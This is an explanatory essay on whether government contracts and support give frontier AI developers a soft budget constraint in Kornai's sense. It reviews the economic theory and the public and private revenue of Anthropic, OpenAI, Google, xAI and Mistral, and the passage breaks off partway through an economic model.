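# Government revenue as a soft budget constraint for frontier AI developers

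## What a soft budget constraint is

An organization has a soft budget constraint when it expects an outside body, usually the state, to cover its losses and keep it going. The term comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who used it in the 1970s to explain how state-owned factories under socialism could lose money year after year without closing. Economists have since applied it to banks, hospitals, local governments and professional football clubs. An organization has a hard budget constraint when it expects to close, or to lose its owners and managers, if it cannot cover its costs.

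Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, are mostly private businesses with very large costs. Governments buy from them and in some places support them in other ways. These companies might therefore come to expect the state to rescue them, as Kornai's factory directors did, which might make them less careful or keep companies running that ought to fail. Whether this happens depends partly on what counts as a soft budget constraint. People often apply the term to any public money that reaches a private company, but Kornai used it more narrowly.

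### Firms that lost money and stayed open

Kornai (1979), in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, traced shortages of consumer goods, housing, materials and labor in socialist economies to common causes. He began his analysis with the single firm. A firm that tries to produce more can run out of physical inputs, buyers or money. Socialist firms typically ran out of inputs first, because their budgets barely limited their spending.

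That limit existed on paper. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 2014) reviews four decades of work on the idea, and its Polish version, *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, describes what happened in practice. Under the rules in official textbooks, a firm's revenue had to cover its spending. When it did not, the state automatically covered the loss, or officials adjusted the prices they controlled to match the firm's costs. Superiors judged directors on whether they met the production plan, so they punished delays in opening a factory but treated cost overruns as minor. Hungary, Poland and Yugoslavia later gave directors a financial interest in profit and let banks lend to firms, but the constraint stayed soft. The small private businesses tolerated under the reforms had hard constraints from the start.

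Kornai (1980), *"Hard" and "soft" budget constraint*, is an article drawn from the book *Economics of Shortage*. The economist Gérard Roland summarizes the book's reasoning in an appreciation reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint*: loss-making state firms never shut down, so they kept demanding more inputs and hardly reacted to prices, and the extra demand produced general shortage. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) explains that the constraint softens when another institution, typically a paternalistic state, pays for spending beyond what a firm or household earns. The more likely the firm thinks such help is, the softer the constraint. Kornai added that the same thing happens in a milder form in market economies with a large public sector.

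By the 1990s Kornai had given up part of his original claim and regarded soft constraints as only one of several conditions for chronic shortage, since private firms and imports can fill the gaps that state firms leave. His example was China, where many state firms still had soft constraints but markets were full of goods. He came to think that the main damage was lost efficiency, which is the part of the theory that could apply to a private company in a market economy.

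*János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* offers a rival account of why the constraints were soft, putting less weight on the state's weak incentive to enforce them. It argues that firms that could not compete for profit competed for control of state resources instead, and that shortages let them turn that control into money. Because the argument depends on the absence of profit, it explains less about companies with shareholders.

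### An expectation, held in advance

Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, proposed a definition that covers most earlier uses of the term. It involves a budget-constrained organization, which has to cover its spending from what it owns and earns, and a supporting organization, such as a ministry, state bank or government customer, which is ready to pay all or part of a deficit. The constraint is soft if the budget-constrained organization expects, before any trouble arises, that it will be helped, and behaves differently as a result.

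People most often forget that a soft budget constraint depends on the expectation of a rescue. Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, calls softness "a mental phenomenon" and complains that readers confuse it with a bailout, which is an event. A company that the government unexpectedly saves once had a hard constraint until that day, while a company whose directors wrongly count on a rescue has a soft one until it goes bankrupt. Kornai treats softness as a matter of degree, given by the probability between 0 and 1 that the people who run the organization assign to a rescue. This probability is called the rescue probability here.

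This makes softness hard to observe. Kornai concedes this and mentions that researchers could survey managers or find measurable quantities that move with the chance of rescue. An outsider has to look at how an AI company borrows, spends and prepares for bad years to infer how likely its board thinks a rescue is.

Each rescue leads other organizations to hope for one. None of the 42 Hungarian hospitals that Kornai followed from 2002 closed before 2007, although many were repeatedly in debt, and he took this as a strong sign of a soft budget constraint. Managers also consider the rescuer's interests. In a hypothetical example from Kornai, the directors of the only large firm in a town work out that its bankruptcy would damage the mayor. A bank may want to save a loan it has already made, a government may fear that one failure will leave a chain of suppliers unpaid, and a politician may want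 votes or the prestige of a famous name. Many of these motives arise only once an organization is in trouble. Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, attributes the problem to this timing. A creditor gains by sounding tough before the trouble starts and by paying up afterwards, and the borrower knows this.

According to Kornai, managers who expect a rescue invest without properly weighing the risks, because they regard the rescuer as a kind of insurer. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Kornai says these managers also neglect small savings and spend less time on the product and more on cultivating possible patrons. Courting officials is only weak evidence of a soft budget constraint at an AI company, because every firm that sells to a government does it, including firms that don't expect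 a rescue.

The effect of a rescue also depends on who is rescued. Guriev points out that when governments saved banks and other companies after 2008, chief executives lost their jobs and shareholders lost their stakes. Directors who expect the same treatment still face something close to a hard constraint, even if the company survives.

### Subsidies, sales and rescues

The 1986 article lists subsidies, tax exemptions and soft credit as the usual ways to soften a budget constraint. The 2014 essay adds debt forgiveness, easier repayment terms and higher prices for goods whose prices the state controls. Each has an ordinary counterpart that looks much the same in the accounts.

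| Form of support | Ordinary version | Softening version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidy | A grant of a set sum, announced in advance | A grant that grows to match the recipient's loss |
| Tax relief | A credit open to any company that builds a data center | A tax bill waived for one company that cannot pay it |
| Credit | A loan at a rate that reflects the risk | A loan to a company that no bank would lend to |
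| Administered price | A regulated price that follows a general rule | A regulated price raised because the seller is short of money |
| Purchase | An order for what an agency needs, at a price other buyers pay | An order enlarged, renewed or repriced because the seller is in trouble |

A made-up example shows the difference between the columns. A developer spends $10 billion a year, earns $9 billion from private customers and receives $1 billion from the government. Suppose the government fixed that sum in January as a grant. If the developer then overspends by $500 million, it has to cover the excess itself, and if it saves that much, it keeps the money. A sale at an agreed price works the same way. Now suppose the developer expects the government to pay whatever is missing in December. It then neither loses money by overspending nor gains any by saving. The constraint is soft if the company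 expects the payment to rise when it does badly. Readers can't tell whether it is soft from the size of the payment, because the government may end up paying exactly $1 billion in all three cases.

So neither a subsidy fixed in advance nor an ordinary sale to a state is soft. Either may be wasteful or sustain a company that private buyers alone would not, but the company still bears the cost of its next mistake. A cost-plus contract, however, includes a little of the December arrangement in its terms, because it repays the supplier's allowed costs and adds a fee. On the other hand, US agencies can usually end a contract even when the supplier is not at fault, a right known as termination for convenience, so government revenue may be less secure than it looks.

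Kornai does not treat government purchases as a separate category, but the 2014 essay mentions them in several places. Its list of rescue methods includes raising a controlled price when an organization earns much of its income at that price. Kornai's hospital study likewise counts a price increase and larger continuing support from the owner as forms of bailout. The 2014 essay also discusses private firms that feel indispensable, such as car and aircraft makers with tens of thousands of workers, or a smaller company with a natural monopoly. It describes a closely related group of big, high-priority projects with public funding, which includes many large military orders, the Channel Tunnel and the supersonic airliner Concorde, which cost twelve times its first estimate. In such projects, no single company is responsible for the whole, public and private money are mixed, and the state is unwilling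 to stop. The essay also lists higher prices on public orders among the favors that a failing firm can obtain by bribery.

A frontier developer could plausibly come to resemble the indispensable firm or the project nobody dares cancel. But Kornai also says that most large corporations in serious trouble neither receive help nor expect it. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a private company faces a hard constraint, and anyone who claims that an AI developer's constraint is soft needs to show why it would be an exception. Government contracts support that claim if agencies come to depend on the product so heavily that the developer can count on their help, but a long list of contracts is not enough by itself.

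Kornai counts European farm subsidies as soft, although farmers know the rules beforehand, because every attempt to cut the payments meets protests and the argument that family farms would go bankrupt. A payment fixed in advance therefore keeps a budget constraint hard only if the government could also let the payment lapse. The same test applies to a five-year software contract in its last year.

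### Losing money and causing harm

Kornai's theory concerns financial trouble. An AI developer can also get into trouble by causing serious harm, and the state's response to that harm needs separate treatment.

If a developer builds more data centers than its customers will pay for, the government can rescue it with a loan, a larger order, or a better price. A solvent developer might also need support, for example after one of its models helps attackers shut down a hospital network. That support may require no new money, since an agency can keep buying when other customers would leave, or the government can decline to impose a penalty. Continued buying alone doesn't prove there was a rescue, because the agency may have investigated and found the company blameless. It is a form of rescue when the company could count on it beforehand, whatever it did.

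The two rescue probabilities can differ. A government could let an overextended developer go bankrupt and a rival buy its models, yet keep using a supplier after an accident because government staff have no substitute for its product. It could also pay to save a national champion from a bad investment, but drop the same company immediately after a scandal. Only the expectation of support after harm directly affects safety spending, meaning the money, staff and computing power a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the chance of serious harm. The two kinds of rescue overlap when injured people sue and the damages threaten the company's solvency.

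### Market discipline and what it misses

Kornai argues that organizations, including profit-seeking companies, have an internal drive to expand, which outside constraints hold back. In good times, each company believes it must grow or fall behind its rivals, banks lend easily because they want to grow too, and investment rises until it hits some limit.

The main restraint on a private company is market discipline, the pressure it faces from customers, lenders, investors and insurers. Customers can leave, lenders can raise the interest rate or refuse to renew a loan, and investors can pay less for new shares or push out the managers. Insurers can raise the premium, exclude a risk from the policy or require precautions before they cover it.

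Government revenue could weaken the pressure that customers, lenders, investors and insurers put on a company. A government order can replace the revenue lost when a customer leaves in disgust. Lenders and investors who believe the state will support a company have less reason to scrutinize it. A company that expects the state to pay for a catastrophe will buy less insurance, and so face less scrutiny from insurers. Low interest rates are poor evidence that lenders expect state support, however, since lenders also charge less to any company with a large and steady customer.

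Even at full strength, market discipline penalizes a company for losses to the people who deal with it. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion, with a perfectly hard budget constraint, releases a model that does $50 billion of damage, all of it to people who never bought anything from the company or lent it money. If courts hold the company liable, its shareholders lose at most $20 billion, because their liability ends with the company's assets, and at least $30 billion of the harm falls on others. If nobody can trace the damage to the model, the shareholders may lose nothing.

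When a government weakens market discipline, outsiders may therefore lose less protection than it first appears. A hard constraint can even harm them, because a company short of money can cut safety spending. Kornai notes a parallel in medicine, where Karen Eggleston and Yu-Chu Shen found that the savings forced by hard constraints can lower the quality of care. A government customer can also demand more testing than private buyers do, or it can demand speed and military usefulness. Either demand would change what the developer is careful about without making its survival more certain.

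State demand for frontier AI thus raises two questions. The first is whether it weakens care, by leading developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The second is whether it prevents exit, the end of a company as an independent business through closure, bankruptcy, sale or nationalization. The answers can differ, because a state could keep a developer in business indefinitely on the condition that it is careful, and a developer with no hope of rescue could still be reckless if most of the damage would fall on other people.

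## How much government money reaches frontier AI developers

US agencies have committed billions of dollars to AI since 2023, but the sums traceable to frontier developers are small compared with what those companies earn from private customers. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, earns a large share of its revenue from the US government, though mostly for work unrelated to AI models.

### Federal AI contracts

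The Brookings Institution has published three counts of federal AI contracts. For the latest, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched a commercial database for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and found 1,743 from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated (legally committed) $7.2 billion under these contracts and could spend up to $91.8 billion. The Department of Defense accounted for $90.7 billion of the potential spending, or about 99%.

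The previous count, covering January 2022 to September 2023, found $675 million in obligated funds and $4.6 billion in potential value, so obligations grew more than tenfold between the two counts. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), a follow-up article by the same researchers, misprints the earlier obligations figure as $355 million, but the 966% growth it reports fits only $675 million. It also reports that civilian agencies' commitments were small, with $197 million at the Department of Commerce, $138 million at Health and Human Services and $45 million at NASA.

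The $7.2 billion covers two and a half years, so it averages a little under $3 billion a year.

The $91.8 billion is even less like income, because it is a sum of contract ceilings, the most that agencies may spend. On a multi-year contract, an agency commits money as it places orders or as Congress provides funds, and the supplier has no claim on money the agency hasn't committed. In the Brookings count, agencies had obligated about 8% of the contracts' potential value. Denford and colleagues found that the largest share of that value was in contracts where the two sides agree on prices for each order.

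Government contracts outside AI also commonly start with small commitments. In the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), a daily list of military awards, the Air Force agreed to spend up to $464 million on maintaining a base in Oklahoma and obligated $15,000 of it that day. The contract runs to 2031, and the Air Force will presumably spend far more than $15,000. A small first commitment therefore doesn't prove that little money will follow, although a contract's ceiling is still a poor guide to income.

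How agencies pay also affects how soft the budget constraint is. Denford and colleagues found a growing number of fixed-price contracts, under which the supplier bears its own overruns, but also several kinds of cost-plus contract. Agencies awarded a significant number of contracts without competition, probably because they thought only one company could do the work. The researchers take both as signs of an immature market. A supplier might also come to feel indispensable under these conditions, as Kornai's car and aircraft makers did.

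Much of the money goes to companies that don't train frontier models. Large established vendors dominate by value, and by the 2024 count these already included the consulting firms Booz Allen Hamilton and Accenture Federal Services and the data-analysis software company Palantir. Such companies can buy access to a developer's models and build them into their own products and services, so some of their fees reach the developer indirectly. A keyword search can't trace those payments. It also picks up equipment that merely contains some AI and misses software orders whose descriptions don't use the term. The Brookings count shows how fast the market is growing but doesn't estimate what frontier developers earn from it.

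### The Pentagon agreements of 2025

The clearest direct purchases are four agreements that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an award with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). The ceilings total $800 million, less than 1% of the potential value in the Brookings count.

The Department of War initially obligated only $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which appears to be the name under which xAI signed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a record in a database of government contracts, shows that OpenAI had received an award on the same terms a month earlier. These commitments to the four companies total about $8 million, or 1% of the figure in the headlines.

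OpenAI's record also shows that by March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised the obligated total by one dollar. Yet OpenAI's military work had grown in the meantime. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the two sides signed an expanded version of the agreement in February. The Pentagon may be paying for some of the work through other agreements, possibly including unpublished ones. Earlier HigherGov database entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*) list the original $1,999,998.

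All four are "other transaction agreements", a flexible form of contract that US agencies use for prototypes and that is exempt from most procurement rules. As with the grant set in January in the earlier example, the Pentagon pays a fixed amount, so the developer covers any cost overrun.

The standard rule on termination for convenience does not automatically cover such agreements, so the right to end one early depends on its terms. That right matters less when the Pentagon has committed only 1% of the ceiling, because it can withhold most of the expected revenue by adding no more money.

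This revenue could become more secure later. US law lets the Pentagon give a company that completes a prototype a follow-on production contract without a new competition, as long as it chose the company competitively the first time. The database lists the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as competitively awarded. A developer might therefore accept $2 million and poor terms now for a chance at a larger, less contested contract. That is an ordinary commercial bet, since the follow-on contract may never come.

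In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages of documents about the four deals, which it had obtained by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials had blacked out large parts of many documents. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Biddle describes a provision in all four agreements that sets up a two-way exchange of data between the company and the military. This kind of cooperation builds dependence, because the more an agency's staff and systems adapt to one developer's models, the more it costs to replace those models, whatever the contract allows.

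The documents also include a version of OpenAI's expanded agreement with a clause calling for "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model should refuse as few military requests as possible. OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon do agree that the Pentagon proposed the clause, so at least one government customer has asked a developer for a less cautious model.

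The Pentagon has since spread its orders more widely, and by May 2026 it had signed agreements with seven companies. It said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or reliance on a single supplier (PYMNTS, *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*). One of the seven, Reflection AI, had not yet announced a commercial product (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A buyer with seven suppliers has less reason to rescue any one of them, but a young company with no private customers could depend on the Pentagon in a way that OpenAI and Google do not.

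### Anthropic's public-sector revenue

Anthropic expected to earn more than $500 million a year from the public sector in 2026. That would have been about 2.6% of its March run-rate (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve), which was $19 billion. Its revenue then grew quickly, reaching $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year, and $500 million would be about 0.7% of the total.

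Even the 0.7% is probably too high, because the forecast assumed that federal agencies would keep buying. In February President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might suffer "material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Losing every government customer would reduce its revenue by less than 1%. Private buyers were a larger risk, because they might respond by delaying purchases, cancelling them or asking for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The government can therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue by much more than the value of its own orders.

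Expected public-sector revenue is also small relative to Anthropic's costs. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. That loss was larger than a full year of the expected public-sector revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue was still rising, but more slowly than before. Anthropic had also committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power. If private demand fell short of those plans, government purchases at their present level could not fill the gap, and a rescue would need far more money.

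### Free licenses and small contracts at OpenAI and Google

Frontier developers earn almost nothing from some of what they supply to agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, has arranged a series of discounts known as OneGov. In August 2025, Anthropic offered its Claude models to agencies in all three branches of government for $1 per agency for up to a year (GSA, 2025). Later that month, GSA announced heavily discounted access to Google's Gemini models and cloud services (GSA, 2025).

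In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (September 2026), OpenAI promised federal, state, local and tribal governments free licenses and half-price usage from October 2026 to the end of 2028. More than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under existing agreements. The license normally costs $15 per user per month, or $180 million a year for one million users. Under the offer, OpenAI earns money only when employees use enough to incur charges, and then at half the usual rate.

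In these deals the developer supports the government, probably in the hope that staff who get used to a product will become paying customers later. If that works, the developer could eventually become harder to abandon. OpenAI estimates that the offer extends to about 23 million public employees, and an agency that has built its daily work around ChatGPT might accept a steep price increase in 2029 to avoid switching. For now, however, the agreement has no minimum commitment, so an agency can stop using the product at any time and OpenAI has no promised revenue to show a lender.

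The direct government awards to OpenAI on public record are small. Besides the $2 million from the Pentagon's AI office, OpenAI received a one-year, $3.5 million agreement from US Cyber Command in October 2025, fully obligated from the start (HigherGov, *HB00012690001*). Together, the two awards equal about 0.03% of OpenAI's annualized revenue for 2025, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put at more than $20 billion. The government's share of revenue is higher than that because agencies also pay for usage and buy OpenAI's models through cloud companies and resellers, but these awards alone could not affect whether OpenAI survives.

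Google sells to governments on a larger scale, mostly office software and cloud computing. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation signed a five-year contract for Google Workspace, which includes email and document software, with a ceiling of $89 million. The department bought it through the reseller Carahsoft, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation awards Google major contract after ‘OneGov’ deal* (2025). Even if the department spends the full amount, it will pay an average of less than $18 million a year. Google Cloud has also announced a $48 million contract with the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the military's supply chains.

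With the Pentagon's AI agreement, these contracts add up to at most $337 million over several years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025. Google has other public contracts, including one under a Pentagon cloud program whose $9 billion ceiling it shares with three rivals, but governments would have to spend $4 billion a year with Google to supply 1% of Alphabet's revenue. Google's lucrative advertising business already supports its AI work, so its managers have little reason to count on the state for money.

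### SpaceX and the cost of xAI

SpaceX merged with xAI early in 2026 and acquired its Grok models. US agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, but they paid mainly for satellite, cargo and astronaut launches and other space services. That share therefore doesn't show that xAI depends on the state more than other frontier developers do. The direct AI purchasing on record is the Pentagon agreement, with its first commitment of $2 million, and SpaceX's selection as one of the Pentagon's newer AI suppliers.

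The AI business lost billions of dollars in 2025, and SpaceX's profitable rocket and satellite business can cover such losses through a cross-subsidy. Public money can contribute to this, but by less than its share of revenue suggests, because SpaceX has to spend most of what it receives for a launch on the launch itself.

A hypothetical company has $20 billion in revenue, including $4 billion from government launches. At a 25% profit margin, the launches yield $1 billion that it can move to its AI unit. If the AI unit loses $5 billion, taxpayers indirectly cover at most a fifth of the loss, and private customers, lenders and shareholders have to cover the rest. If the loss grows to $6 billion the next year, the government still pays $4 billion for the same launches, and the company has to find the extra $1 billion elsewhere. The cross-subsidy keeps the AI unit going longer than revenue from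 its own customers would, but the company as a whole still has a hard budget constraint.

The budget constraint would soften if the government paid more for launches because the AI unit was in trouble. US agencies buy most SpaceX launches at fixed prices, which limits this. Under a cost-plus contract, SpaceX could not bill AI losses to a rocket program, because the government repays only costs that belong to the contracted work. The company might still try to charge more of its shared overheads, such as headquarters staff, to government programs, and auditors would have to catch the shift.

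The government's dependence on SpaceX is a stronger reason to think the company might have a soft budget constraint in AI. NASA and the military would find it hard to replace SpaceX's rockets quickly. If losses on AI threatened the whole company, officials might help it to protect the launches, and managers who foresaw this could take larger risks with xAI than an independent developer would. But the government could instead protect the launches by supporting a sale of the rocket business in bankruptcy while the AI unit closed. Whether SpaceX has a soft constraint in AI therefore depends on whether its managers think the two businesses would be separated in a crisis, which the revenue figures don't show.

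### Mistral and governments outside the United States

In January 2026, France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the best-known French developer. A framework agreement sets the terms on which public bodies can place orders and, like the ceiling on an American contract, need not commit much money. It is unclear how much the ministry has ordered or what share of Mistral's revenue comes from the state.

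Unlike a buyer of ordinary software, France wants a domestic supplier whose service American officials cannot cut off, and Mistral has few European rivals that could replace it. A small order from a customer with that motive could raise the probability of a rescue more than a larger order from one of the agencies using OpenAI's discount. So far this argument rests on incentives, with no example of a payment to Mistral that grew because the company was in trouble.

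The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2025, which describe areas of cooperation but commit no money to purchases. That September, the Ministry of Defence separately gave Google a £400 million cloud contract. It is larger than any American contract described here that Google holds alone, and is also mainly for computing services.

### Support that is not a purchase

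Governments also help AI developers without buying anything from them. In the United States, most of this help goes to whoever builds the data centers and power plants, often a cloud or energy company that then charges the developer to use them. The types of help differ in whether the amount could grow when a company runs short of money.

Tax relief mostly could not soften a developer's budget constraint. Under a law passed in 2025, American companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment, such as servers, in the year they start using it, and many states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. Both rules are open to any company that qualifies. The deduction is worth less in a bad year, because a company with no taxable profit saves no tax until it earns some. A credit that the Treasury paid out in cash, or that a company could sell to another taxpayer, would help a loss-making developer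 more. But the amount would still depend on the size of the investment, so the credit would soften the constraint only if officials enlarged it for a company in difficulty.

Access to federal land and faster permits save developers time. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. A faster permit doesn't give a developer money to pay its debts, but if a developer leasing public land stopped paying rent, officials could lower or postpone it.

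Loans are the kind of government money most likely to grow. The same order told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large data-center projects, and listed loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and commitments to buy a project's output as possible forms. Once a government has lent to a project or guaranteed its debts, it loses money if the project fails, so it has a reason to lend more or ease the terms. It can have a similar reason to help a developer it hasn't lent to. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. If Microsoft got into financial trouble, the department would have to worry about its loan to Constellation.

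The government can also expand its help with exports. A second order of July 2025 set up a program to sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad, and directed agencies to support it with loans, guarantees and technical help. If foreign sales fell short of expectations, officials who had promoted them might offer buyers cheaper credit. But a developer that relies on this help also risks having the same government block its exports. Business Standard reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions.

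### Softness by developer

The table uses the definition of softness given earlier. The last column is a judgment based on the contracts and incentives described above, because none of the companies has revealed what its board expects.

| Developer | Government share of revenue | Contract length | Ease of cancellation | Softness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.6% expected at the March 2026 pace; at most about 0.7% at the third-quarter pace | Two years for the Pentagon agreement | Easy: the president ordered agencies to stop using its models | No sign of it |
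| OpenAI | Unknown; two known awards come to about 0.03% of a year's sales | Two years for the Pentagon agreement; 27 months for the discount | Easy: the discount has no minimum commitment | Little now; could rise if agencies come to depend on ChatGPT |
| Google | Unknown; probably very small | Two years for the Pentagon agreement; five for Transportation's office software | Moderate: moving email and cloud systems takes time | Little: advertising profits can cover AI losses |
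| SpaceX (xAI) | About a fifth for the whole company in 2025; unknown for AI | Varies for launches; short for the first AI agreement | Easy for AI, hard for launches | Possible, if officials would save the whole company to protect launches |
| Mistral | Unknown | Framework agreement with the armed forces | Unclear; few European substitutes | Possible, because France wants a domestic supplier |

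## How an expected rescue changes what a company does

The known AI contracts are too small to keep a frontier developer solvent, but a government that buys little now might still pay a great deal in a crisis. Whether a developer can count on that depends on what the government would gain by paying. Economists have found several reasons why a funder might cover a failure that it would never have agreed in advance to cover, and one of the most influential is not political.

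### Paying to finish a bad project

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models a bank that lends to two kinds of project. A quick project needs one loan and pays off soon. A slow project needs a second loan and is not worth starting. Managers know which kind they have, but the bank finds out only after making the first loan.

In round numbers, a quick project costs $100 million and returns $130 million. A slow project costs $100 million, then needs another $100 million, and returns $150 million in total, so it loses $50 million. But the bank learns that a project is slow only after it has spent the first $100 million. If it stops there, it loses the whole sum. If it lends the second $100 million, it gets back $150 million and loses only $50 million overall, so it lends again.

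Managers can make the same calculation before they apply. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that managers gain personally from a finished project, for instance in reputation or perks, and end up worse off if the bank cuts the project short. A manager with a slow project therefore asks for a first loan only if they expect a second. If the personal gain from finishing equals the personal loss from being cut short, a manager who thinks a second loan is more likely than not will start.

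Suppose ten managers apply, eight with quick projects and two with slow ones. The bank earns $240 million on the quick projects and loses $100 million on the slow ones. If it could bind itself never to lend a second time, the managers of the slow projects would not apply and it would keep the full $240 million. The bank can promise this, but once the first $100 million is spent, it and the manager of a slow project both gain by abandoning the agreement. Dewatripont and Maskin therefore treat soft budget constraints as normal and ask how some economies avoid them.

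In *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, Maskin (1996) acknowledges a gap in this argument. A bank might deter slow projects by refusing a few second loans and earning a reputation for toughness. The models assume that this doesn't work, but they don't explain why. The gap could matter a lot for AI. A government with hundreds of software suppliers has good reason to let one fail as a lesson to the others, but a government facing a single enormous developer in a single crisis may have no other developer to deter.

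Governments also have more reasons than banks to lend again. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) considers a funder that cares about employment as well as profit. Suppose the slow project returns only $90 million. A bank would stop funding it because finishing it would lose $10 million, but a government that values the jobs at $30 million would finish it.

A half-built data center is a sunk cost of this kind, so a government that has lent money to build one is in the bank's position. An agency that pays for software by the month is in a different position, because it has spent nothing on the developer's next project and loses nothing by refusing to fund the rest of it.

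### Why many lenders are harder to persuade

Dewatripont and Maskin propose solving the problem by dividing the money among lenders. It is not obvious why this would work, because a second bank could lend when the first runs out of money.

Suppose that a slow project, once finished, is worth either $600 million or nothing. Close supervision by the original bank costs $150 million and raises the chance of success from 15% to 50%. A bank with enough money for both loans will supervise, because it then expects $300 million from the project, or $150 million after paying for supervision, the same return as before.

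Now suppose the original bank has only enough for one loan, so a new bank has to make the other. The new bank can't see how well the original bank supervised the project. Even if it assumes good supervision, and so a 50% chance of success, it must ask for $200 million of the $600 million to get its $100 million back on average. That leaves the original bank with $400 million if the project succeeds. Supervision raises the chance of success by 35 percentage points, which is now worth $140 million to the original bank, less than the $150 million cost, so it doesn't supervise. The new bank expects this and refuses to lend, since a 15% chance of $600 million is worth only $90 million. The manager foresees the refusal and never starts the project.

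The budget constraint is hard because nobody who can watch the project closely also has the money to finish it. Dewatripont and Maskin add that this depends on a lender's spare cash rather than its total size, and that budget constraints are soft under a socialist state partly because the state can print money. Having more lenders also makes it harder to get them all to agree on a rescue.

This suggests that an independent developer with many separate investors faces a harder budget constraint than one with a single rich patron, which need not be a state. Alphabet already funds Google's AI work and has inside knowledge of it, so it resembles the bank with two loans more closely than any ministry does. SpaceX's support for xAI has the same structure.

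This kind of hard budget constraint can also discourage good long-term projects. Dewatripont and Maskin extend the model to include very profitable projects that take two periods. Small lenders are reluctant to continue funding these too, so capable managers choose quick projects with modest returns. Lenders then have no reason to grow, because a large lender would mostly attract bad slow projects. The same economy could instead settle on large lenders and long projects. In the model, everyone is at least as well off that way, even though some bad projects get money. A government that offers AI developers patient funding could cite this result, but it would have to accept some waste.

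Picking the good projects in advance would avoid the waste, but it is difficult in a new field. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Qian and Xu in which a state that can't stop bad projects halfway relies on committees to screen them beforehand. Screening works fairly well where the science is settled, as in Soviet aerospace, and badly where it is new, as in early Soviet computing. AI research is probably closer to early computing.

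### Political support, sole suppliers and switching costs

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the second loan makes money, but politicians may fund a company even when the funding won't. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms*, argue that governments usually know which state enterprises are inefficient and keep them that way to win support. Their examples include the British coal industry, where Labour kept very inefficient mines open largely to please unionized workers.

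In their model, a politician offers a firm a subsidy to employ people it doesn't need. Suppose a private firm keeps 1,000 unneeded workers at $100,000 each. Its shareholders will want at least $100 million to agree. The workers' support is worth $80 million to the politician, and the subsidy does the politician only $50 million worth of political damage because each taxpayer loses so little. The politician therefore pays, although the public gets nothing for its $100 million. If the finance ministry or angry taxpayers raised the political damage above the value of the workers' support, the deal would collapse.

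An AI developer could offer politicians military capability or a data center in a politically useful district instead of surplus jobs. Shleifer and Vishny also consider a "decency" constraint, which limits the subsidies that profitable firms can receive. If voters object to subsidizing profitable AI companies, politicians would find it easier to subsidize a loss-making independent developer than Google.

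Shleifer and Vishny apply the term "soft budget constraint" to these subsidies in general. That is too broad under Kornai's later definition, because the politician is buying something and may pay the firm the same sum in good years and bad. Maskin notes that a closely related model has no sequence of events, so no one in it can break a promise. The political motive softens the constraint when the politician would pay more to stop the firm from closing.

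A company can also make itself worth rescuing by being the only one that supplies something people need. Segal (1998), in *Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint*, shows that such a company may neglect its costs on purpose. Maskin and Xu give a simplified version. If the monopolist invests in cutting its costs, it earns a profit π*. If it doesn't, it makes a loss, so its profit π** is negative, but society still gains S** from its product. The government would pay up to S** to keep production going, and the company can bargain for a share λ of that. It does better by not investing when

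π** + λS** > π*.

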